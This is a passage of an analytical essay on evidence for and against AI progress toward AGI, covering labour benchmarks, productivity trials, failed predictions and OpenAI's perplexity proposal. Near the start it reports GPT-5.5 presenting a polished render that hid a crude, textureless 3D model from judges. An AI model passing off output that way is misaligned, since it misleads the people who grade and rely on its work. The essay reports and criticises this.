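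Automated judges made the newest models look much better than they were. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but judges had to open the 3D file to notice that the model the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures.

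The results also limit what the trend in time horizons can show. On these projects, agents did no worse on work that takes people longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### Office work in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the work that people do in offices. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and in each sector chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

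Another expert in the same occupation compares unlabeled work from the AI and a human professional, then picks the better one or calls a tie. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, so 50% means the AI is roughly on par with the professionals. Grading a comparison took more than an hour on average, compared with 11 minutes for a project in the Remote Labor Index. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so the grades depend heavily on taste.

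| | Best score on the Remote Labor Index | Best score on GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2025 | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| February 2026 | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Later in 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |

The last GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI has an interest in how its own models score, but when it launched the test it reported that a competitor's model had done best.

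OpenAI's launch tables for Astra cover dozens of tests but not GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra may have stopped too soon, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. Astra did better than Sol on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. OpenAI reported a rise from 18.1% for Sol to 41.4% for Astra, while Artificial Analysis, using its own version of the test, found a smaller rise, from 60% to 69%.

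### Why the two scores are so far apart

AI models score much higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index because the tests measure different work, so neither score alone shows how many office jobs AI can do. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing and produce documents or spreadsheets, which current models handle well. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer and often depend on seeing or hearing whether something is right.

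An AI can win or tie 85% of comparisons and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised, because a loss caused by an ugly slide lowers the win rate as much as a loss caused by a wrong dose of medicine.

Both tests leave out some of the hardest parts of a job. The agent gets one complete set of instructions and has no client to question or colleagues to coordinate with. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out some of the context. Brand and Burnham think a very high score would mean that professionals spent more of their time delegating work and checking the results, as programmers already do, not that AI could replace them.

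Neither test supports the strong claim that there has been no progress toward AGI, unless doing a wider range of paid work doesn't count as progress. Gains also appear outside these two tests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting more than 60,000 ratings. They found AI mostly improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few.

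### Developers with and without AI

A model might do well on isolated tasks without making the people who use it more productive. Programming is the best place to check this, because developers were early users of AI and their work leaves detailed records.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. When developers had access to an AI tool that suggested code as they typed, they completed 26% more tasks, though the plausible range is wide, from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

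In July 2025 METR published a smaller trial that found the opposite. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source programs they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. This mistake matters because many claims about productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

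The trials covered different situations. METR's developers knew their programs so well that AI could help them less, while a new employee might save hours by asking an AI how an unfamiliar program works. METR's trial also used models from early 2025.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI had begun to help. Developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot with those tasks, so METR thought its results understated the benefit. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the follow-up doesn't reliably measure how much they speed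 up work.

### From more code to more software

Even if developers write code faster, colleagues usually have to review each submitted change, called a pull request, before merging it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a target of doubling their output. AI eventually wrote about 90% of the pull requests, and their number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

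The company coped by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. Less human review may be fine for small changes, but it makes the number of pull requests a poor measure of useful work. Setting a target for that number also gives developers a reason to submit unnecessary changes.

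AI-written pull requests were larger and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers merged them at the same rate as other pull requests, which suggests the code was usually acceptable in the end. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar evidence from an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

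*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) was a much larger study and covered stages of the work closer to the customer. It used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who didn't. Tools that complete code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding coding agents that work with a developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

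The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, the developers produced 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, however, so a better app may replace a worse one without raising total use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which output depends mostly on whichever input is scarcest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, the standard formula for this situation is

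output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's contribution, *H* is the human contribution, and both start at 1. The equal weights are only for illustration.

| AI contribution | Human contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.47 |

Raising the AI's contribution by 180% increases output by 24%, and any further increase adds almost nothing. But if people then contribute 20% more, output is 47% higher than at the start. By this model, a large and real improvement in AI can have a small effect on output.

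### The claim that 95% of companies got no return

Critics often cite *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as evidence that AI does little for businesses. It became famous in August 2025 for finding that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion on it.

The evidence for that figure is thin. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. An organisation that saved some time but hadn't measured it would count as a failure.

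The 95% also includes organisations that never tried AI tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations in the interviews, it would be two or three organisations. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report gave a success rate of 40% of all organisations.

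The report attributed the failures to tools that, users complained, didn't remember feedback or adapt to how the company worked. This is close to Sutton's criticism that LLMs cannot learn on the job. However, the NANDA project develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended agents with memory as the solution, so the diagnosis also suited the project's own work.

### AI agents doing AI research

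AI companies have strong reasons to use their models in their own research, and their staff know the models well. Slow adoption should therefore matter less at these companies than at other businesses.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an unusually realistic test, in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. Each paper's authors, who had already worked on the question themselves, graded the results.

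The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The authors may also have been hard to satisfy because they had their own answers in mind. But the agents' success at engineering and failure at research fit METR's finding in November that models couldn't design a useful evaluation.

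Anthropic's figures suggest much faster change. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise is due to lenient ratings. The Center for AI Safety's experience with automated judges is a reason to be cautious about the figures.

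Both results could be correct, because much of the work in a laboratory is engineering. If the 26% is a share of working hours, and Claude does that work instantly while everything else takes as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's models had been gaining capability about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused most of that acceleration, it must also be helping people with much of the work it doesn't lead, or doing more experiments than people would have had time for.

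### Missing ability, slow adoption and human bottlenecks

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the best-known explanation based on slow adoption. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. Technologies take decades to spread because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise and lawmakers have to write new rules. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned the factories around the motors.

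One objection to this explanation is that AI is already spreading quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having used a tool is different from relying on it. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

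Patel's argument is harder for them to answer. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories because a motor can't adapt to a factory, but a new employee can adapt to a company, so the company doesn't have to reorganise. If a company has to redesign its work around an AI, the AI probably lacks some of the flexibility that "general" implies. Slow adoption can therefore be partly a result of missing ability, but not entirely, because a company may also hesitate for legal reasons. A bank knows who is responsible when an employee approves a bad loan, but may not know who is responsible when an AI does.

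The review bottleneck would disappear if models improved until their code was always correct, but needing review doesn't show that a worker lacks intelligence. Companies check the work of competent people too. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, people reviewed 89% of pull requests even before AI wrote most of them.

Which explanation matters most depends on the work. Missing ability best explains the results of the Remote Labor Index and the research experiment, because the testers gave the agents everything they needed and most of the results were still unacceptable. It is a weaker explanation for the work that GDPval covers, where experts usually judge the AI's output to be at least as good as a professional's. Bottlenecks are a good explanation in software, where the amount of code has risen much faster than the number of releases.

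AI may also change what people buy without replacing the people who produce it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the conclusion that AI creates work for freelancers, but the finding is still a reason not to judge AI's usefulness only by the number of jobs it eliminates.

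### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Experiment | If ability is missing | If adoption is slow | If review is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an AI a whole job with full access to files and colleagues, and have experts judge the results blind | Most results are unacceptable | Most results are acceptable | Most results are acceptable |
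| Compare new companies built around AI with similar older ones | Little difference | New companies produce far more per worker | Little difference unless they review less |
| Give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams that use AI | Little change in output | Little change in output | Output rises sharply |

The third experiment would need to record why reviewers sent work back. If they spent their time correcting serious mistakes, a rise in output would be evidence that the AI lacks some abilities, as well as that review is a bottleneck. If most of the delay came from work waiting in a queue, the bottleneck would be the better explanation. The experiment would also need to include teams without AI, because extra reviewers might help any team.

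Another approach would be for a company to use one version of a model for two years while its staff learned to work with it. Any gain in output would have to come from better use of the model, so a large gain would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Companies usually replace a model within months, which makes it hard to tell whether output rose because the model improved or because people got better at using it.

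### Why profits and share prices are weak evidence

AI companies' finances are weak evidence of how intelligent their systems are. Critics cite the companies' losses as evidence that the technology is overrated, while supporters cite their growing revenue and market value.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a model that costs $4 billion to run, and spends $12 billion developing the next one. It loses $6 billion because it is investing heavily, even though customers pay far more for the current model than it costs to serve them. If it stopped its research, it would make a $6 billion profit from the same model.

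Competition also makes profit a poor measure of usefulness. If three companies had equally capable systems, each would have to cut its prices to keep customers, and most of the benefit would go to users. The *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. That value doesn't appear in the companies' accounts. A product can also make a lot of money without being intelligent, as spreadsheets have for decades.

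Revenue is somewhat better evidence than profit, because customers who keep paying presumably find the product useful. But a company may be paying to experiment, or because its competitors are. Patel's comparison with wages could also understate how much work AI does, because a system that did a lawyer's work for a hundredth of the price would bring in only a hundredth of the lawyer's pay. Low revenue could mean that AI does little work or that it does a lot of work cheaply, and researchers would have to measure the work itself to find out which.

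Share prices depend on what investors expect about future profits, competition and interest rates. In January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model that it said had been cheap to train. The price fell because AI seemed to be advancing more cheaply than investors had expected, and they feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

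## Past predictions, and measurements that would tell progress from hype

Revenue and productivity figures can fit several accounts of what AI can do, and people usually choose an account after seeing the figures. A dated prediction with a clear test makes this harder. Critics and enthusiasts have both made such predictions, but few have reached their deadlines. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

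### Marcus's list and his bet with Brundage

On 30 May 2022 Elon Musk wrote of 2029, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of them. Musk did not take the bet.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. It covers ten tasks, four of them from the 2022 list, and runs to the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

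| Task | Where it appears | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Unresolved |
| Do the same for a new novel | Both | Unresolved |
| Work as "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | 2022 list | Not done |
| Reliably write "bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description | Both | Unresolved; Claude has written much longer Lean proofs, but with experts directing it |
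| Convert "arbitrary proofs" from the literature into a form a computer can check | Both | Partly done; AI has converted some very hard proofs |
| Learn the basics of "almost any new video game" within minutes or hours | Bet | Partly done; Astra learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write short biographies without inventing anything | Bet | Unresolved |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Bet | Unresolved |
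| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Bet | Not done |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Bet | Not done |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Bet | Disputable; the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts |

Marcus may still be right that AI has not succeeded at any of the ten tasks as the bet strictly words them, because "arbitrary" and "almost any" are demanding conditions. But AI is much closer on proofs and games than when he agreed to the bet.

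Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. Mowshowitz wrote in November that AI systems remain remarkably bad at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, found that they wrote better when she asked them to predict the next scene of an obscure detective novel than when she asked them to write one.

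If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks only $2,000. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% confident of winning to take Brundage's side (20,000/22,000 ≈ 0.91). Marcus will probably win. But he could win even if AI did the other seven tasks, and AI that did those would have improved greatly since 2024, so his winning wouldn't show that progress had been small. The 2022 list is a better test because it requires only three tasks out of five.

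### LeCun's examples of what text cannot teach

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if someone pushes a table, an object on it obviously moves too, but he believed that no text in the world explains this. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text is "never going to learn about this".

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and LLMs soon answered such questions correctly, so LeCun's prediction failed as he worded it. Later models' training data may have included discussions of his example, and GPT-4 was also trained on images, but models can answer new versions of the question too. His remaining argument is that describing a moving table is different from controlling a hand that has to steady the object.

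In March 2023 he posed a harder puzzle. Seven gears sit in a ring, each meshing with its two neighbours. If someone turns gear 3 clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? None of the gears can move, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible all the way round a ring with an odd number of gears. GPT-4 got this wrong at first, but got it right when a user added that the question came from Yann LeCun, who doubted the abilities of systems like it. The hint contained no mechanics, so GPT-4 could do the reasoning but did not do it reliably. This is much better evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable than that text can never teach such reasoning.

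### Forecasters who underestimated AI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

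On four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists had given them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse despite their better general forecasting records. The four questions are not independent tests, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could make all the answers wrong. All four also concerned exam-like tasks with answer keys, on which current training works best, so the forecasters might have done better on questions about household robots.

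Forecasts of AGI itself have changed quickly. Between two large surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecast moved between the two surveys.

### Dated promises by executives

| Who and when | What they said | Deadline | Outcome |
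|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of the next year | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings, but he set no test |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Impossible to score |
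| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| Altman, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met this goal |
| Altman, October 2025 | "a true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Unresolved |

Altman's January statement contains the word "may", so it could not turn out wrong. Amodei's was bolder and more useful. The share he predicted was right for some companies, but his date was much too early for the industry. At the company described in the study of code review, AI eventually wrote about 90% of the pull requests. Amodei later said that his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with, but he had not limited it to those companies when he made it.

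OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built the research intern. *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI* describes data OpenAI released that month on how its models had sped up its research since the start of the year. Releasing data is more than most companies do, but OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result. When Altman announced the goal, he did not say which tasks an intern would have to complete.

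### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its numerical forecasts for earlier years was that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025. The best public models scored about 75% that summer.

The benchmark's faulty problems make even this clear result harder to interpret. OpenAI's later audit implies that a perfect programmer might score only 84%, so the forecast score may have been higher than anyone could achieve honestly.

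In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 24 months away would take about 37 months. On these figures the scenario was too fast, but much closer than forecasts that AI would stall. The forecasters were grading their own predictions, which matters most for the descriptive ones because grading them requires more judgement.

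Naam compares the *AI 2027* scenario with work inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of the longest tasks on which AI succeeded 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario had implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence for judging a scenario. He made little use of Anthropic's figures because, he writes, the company had not released data of the same detail and quality.

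### How both sides move their standards

Critics often use one example to stand for a larger ability, then say the example was never the real issue once a system masters it. LeCun used the table example to stand for physical understanding, and he now emphasises cars and robots. The new examples are fair, since he has always argued that intelligence depends on knowing the physical world. But a system's success on the original example is still evidence against a critic's view if the critic would have cited failure as support for it.

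For example, suppose a critic is 80% sure that models trained on text lack physical understanding. He thinks a model without that understanding has a 10% chance of answering the table question correctly, and a model with it has a 90% chance. If the model answers wrongly, his confidence should rise to about 97%. If it answers correctly, his confidence should fall to about 31%. If he accepts the first change but ignores the second, his confidence can only rise.

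Enthusiasts more often change the scope of a claim, its date or the meaning of a word. Amodei narrowed his statement about code from the industry to certain companies, and Musk moved his predicted date for robotaxis from one year to the next. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and then called AGI a spiritual concept. A company can also wait until it has seen the results to choose which harness or effort setting to announce.

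Changing a standard can be reasonable, because people learn what a test measures by watching machines pass it. Before Deep Blue, for example, many people thought that playing chess at world-champion level required general intelligence, and they were right to abandon that belief. Someone who changes a standard honestly says that the old test has been passed, explains what that implies, and states the new test before anyone attempts it.

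### What a good indicator needs

The oldest bet of this kind, and the one with the best rules, dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine has to fool at least two of the judges and also do well when they rank how human each candidate seems. GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time in 2025, but the conversations lasted five minutes. That result clearly doesn't settle the bet, because Kapor and Kurzweil fixed the interview length in advance.

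Sarma and colleagues also want governments to set some conditions in advance. They suggest that planners should stop assuming AGI is far away if AI completes several-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

LeCun's table shows why the problems must be new. Once he described it in public, anyone could write about it, and later models could learn the answer from that writing. Keeping problems secret delays this, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They favour tests that add new questions every month or generate them during the test.

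An AI system's score is meaningful when compared with how people perform. The claim "smarter than any one human" can't be checked unless someone specifies which people, which tasks and how much time. The comparison should also include price, because an agent that spends $1,000 on a $600 job can do the work, but few clients will pay for it.

Testers also need to report every failure and all human help. OpenAI left the failure rate out of its October release of mathematical manuscripts, and Alpöge has not published the prompts he gave Claude. Without this information, readers can't tell how much the systems can do alone. Finally, someone with no stake in the result should run the test. OpenAI judged its own research intern, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, and Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own scenario. Sarma and colleagues recommend long-term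 funding for evaluators outside the laboratories. They also recommend keeping forecasting institutions independent of the companies whose future they predict.

### Seven indicators

The indicators below would help decide between the critics' claims and the companies'. The thresholds are judgement calls, and the two sides would have to agree on them before seeing any results.

| What to measure | How a company could game it | Latest value | Against the critics | For the critics |
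|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting learning**: improvement over three months in an unfamiliar job, compared with a new employee | Retrain the model during the trial, or fill its notes with answers | No 2026 figure; GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories in 2025 | It improves on new cases about as fast as the employee | It recalls more facts but handles new cases no better |
| **Transfer to an untrained field**: blind-graded legal or medical work, before and after training on checkable tasks | Slip legal and medical tasks into the training | No figure for a frontier model; a 2025 experiment on a small one gave mixed results | Clear gains, with no more serious errors | Gains only in mathematics, code and similar subjects |
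| **Unaided paid projects**: share of freelance projects that a client would accept | Train on similar projects, or spend without limit | 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index (July 2026) | More than half, at below the freelancer's price | Under a quarter at the end of 2027, while exam-like scores keep rising |
| **Learning efficiency**: moves needed in new games by outside designers, compared with first-time players | Train on thousands of generated games | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | It still matches people in a completely new format | Its score collapses in the new format |
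| **Reliability**: length of task completed 99% of the time | Exclude messy tasks, or exploit the scoring | No published figure; about 70 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A full working day | Still minutes, while the 50% horizon reaches weeks |
| **Research judgement**: share of open questions on which specialists accept the agent's results | Pick questions that are nearly solved, or hide failures | None of two in a 2026 experiment | Specialists accept its work as often as a doctoral student's | It does the engineering, but specialists reject its conclusions |
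| **Physical work**: household jobs finished in homes the robot has never entered | Have a person control the robot remotely, or rehearse in similar rooms | No comparable figure | It learns a new kitchen after a few demonstrations | It works only in rooms like those it practised in |

No single row would settle the dispute, because the critics disagree about what is missing. Sutton cares most about lasting learning, LeCun about physical work, and Marcus about transfer and reliability. If a system did well on the first five rows but could not load a dishwasher, that would refute most of Marcus's case, but much of LeCun's would still hold.

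The first two rows have no current values, although they test the abilities that critics most often say are missing. These abilities are slow and expensive to measure. A three-month trial costs far more than a set of exam questions, and the model being tested may be obsolete before the trial ends. Only a company can supply the "before" model that the transfer test needs. The lack of data therefore doesn't show that models would do badly.

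### OpenAI's proposal to publish perplexity

All seven indicators test finished systems. In November Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tracking an earlier stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most methods in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to publish how good their base models are at prediction. A base model has been pre-trained but not yet fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning.

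His main purpose is safety. According to Mint's *Explained*, he wants companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they are better at monitoring AI. But one could also use the same numbers to check whether the basic method is still improving.

The measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

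log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is the average of the penalty that pre-training tries to reduce. If each word in the text "good morning" is one token, and a model gives "good" a probability of 1/8 and then "morning" a probability of 1/2, the penalties are 2.08 and 0.69. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is 4, which means the predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

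OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI used private code to avoid contamination. The figures below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the perplexities are calculated from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with this level |
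|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

These small changes add up over a long text. A model that predicts a file well can compress it, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, a file of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,430 bits. At 0.76 it takes about 1,100, or 23% less. To improve that much, a model has to learn more than common phrases. For example, it can better predict the expected result in a test of a program if it can work out what the program does.

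### The fall in perplexity in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models that OpenAI disclosed. The models' pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and a little over five months at the new one.

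The data are evidence against the view that pre-training had permanently stalled, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats them as confirmation that it had not. But OpenAI's curve did look almost flat for several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the base model, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Critics who said in 2025 that OpenAI's base models had hardly improved were therefore mostly right, but any who predicted that the models would not improve were wrong within months.

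The cause of the change is less certain. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI automating the work. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problems, and then applied its accumulated ideas and unused computing power all at once. If so, part of the fast decline is a one-off, and extrapolating it into 2027 would be a mistake. Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

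The curve's shape could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small. He also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For example, if a model's penalties on a file add up to 900 and the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits it into 900 larger tokens, the same total gives 1.00, and the model looks worse without having changed. An uncorrected change like this could have hidden some progress after GPT-4.

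### What perplexity would and would not reveal

Perplexity does not measure most of what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
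| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while log-perplexity hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest log-perplexity of the four models but scored 12 points lower than o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Someone who looked only at perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses.

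Better perplexity doesn't even guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the less accurate of two models can have the better perplexity, because the measure also depends on how confident they are. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gets eight right and is always 99% confident, while the other gets seven right and is always 70% confident. Their log-perplexities are 0.93 and 0.61, and lower is better, so the less accurate model scores much better. Its confidence does match its accuracy, which deserves some credit, but anyone who wants correct answers would choose the other model.

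Nobody knows the lowest score that a model could reach, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only about 14% if it were 0.20. The size of a drop therefore doesn't show how much there is left to learn, let alone how far away AGI is.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures its models on its own data. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

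A company that wanted to advertise progress could cheat by training on code very similar to the test, while one trying to stay within a safety limit would want its model to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so score poorly on perplexity, but it would lose little ability. They still think that limits on perplexity would do some good, alongside other measures.

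In the dispute about AGI, published perplexity figures would mainly show whether each new generation of base models predicts unfamiliar text better than the last. They can't test lasting learning, because the model's weights don't change while it reads the text. They also don't show whether a model can choose a goal or act on a prediction. LeCun could accept every figure and still say that predicting text is the wrong task. Results on OpenAI's code would also be weak evidence of progress in medicine or law.

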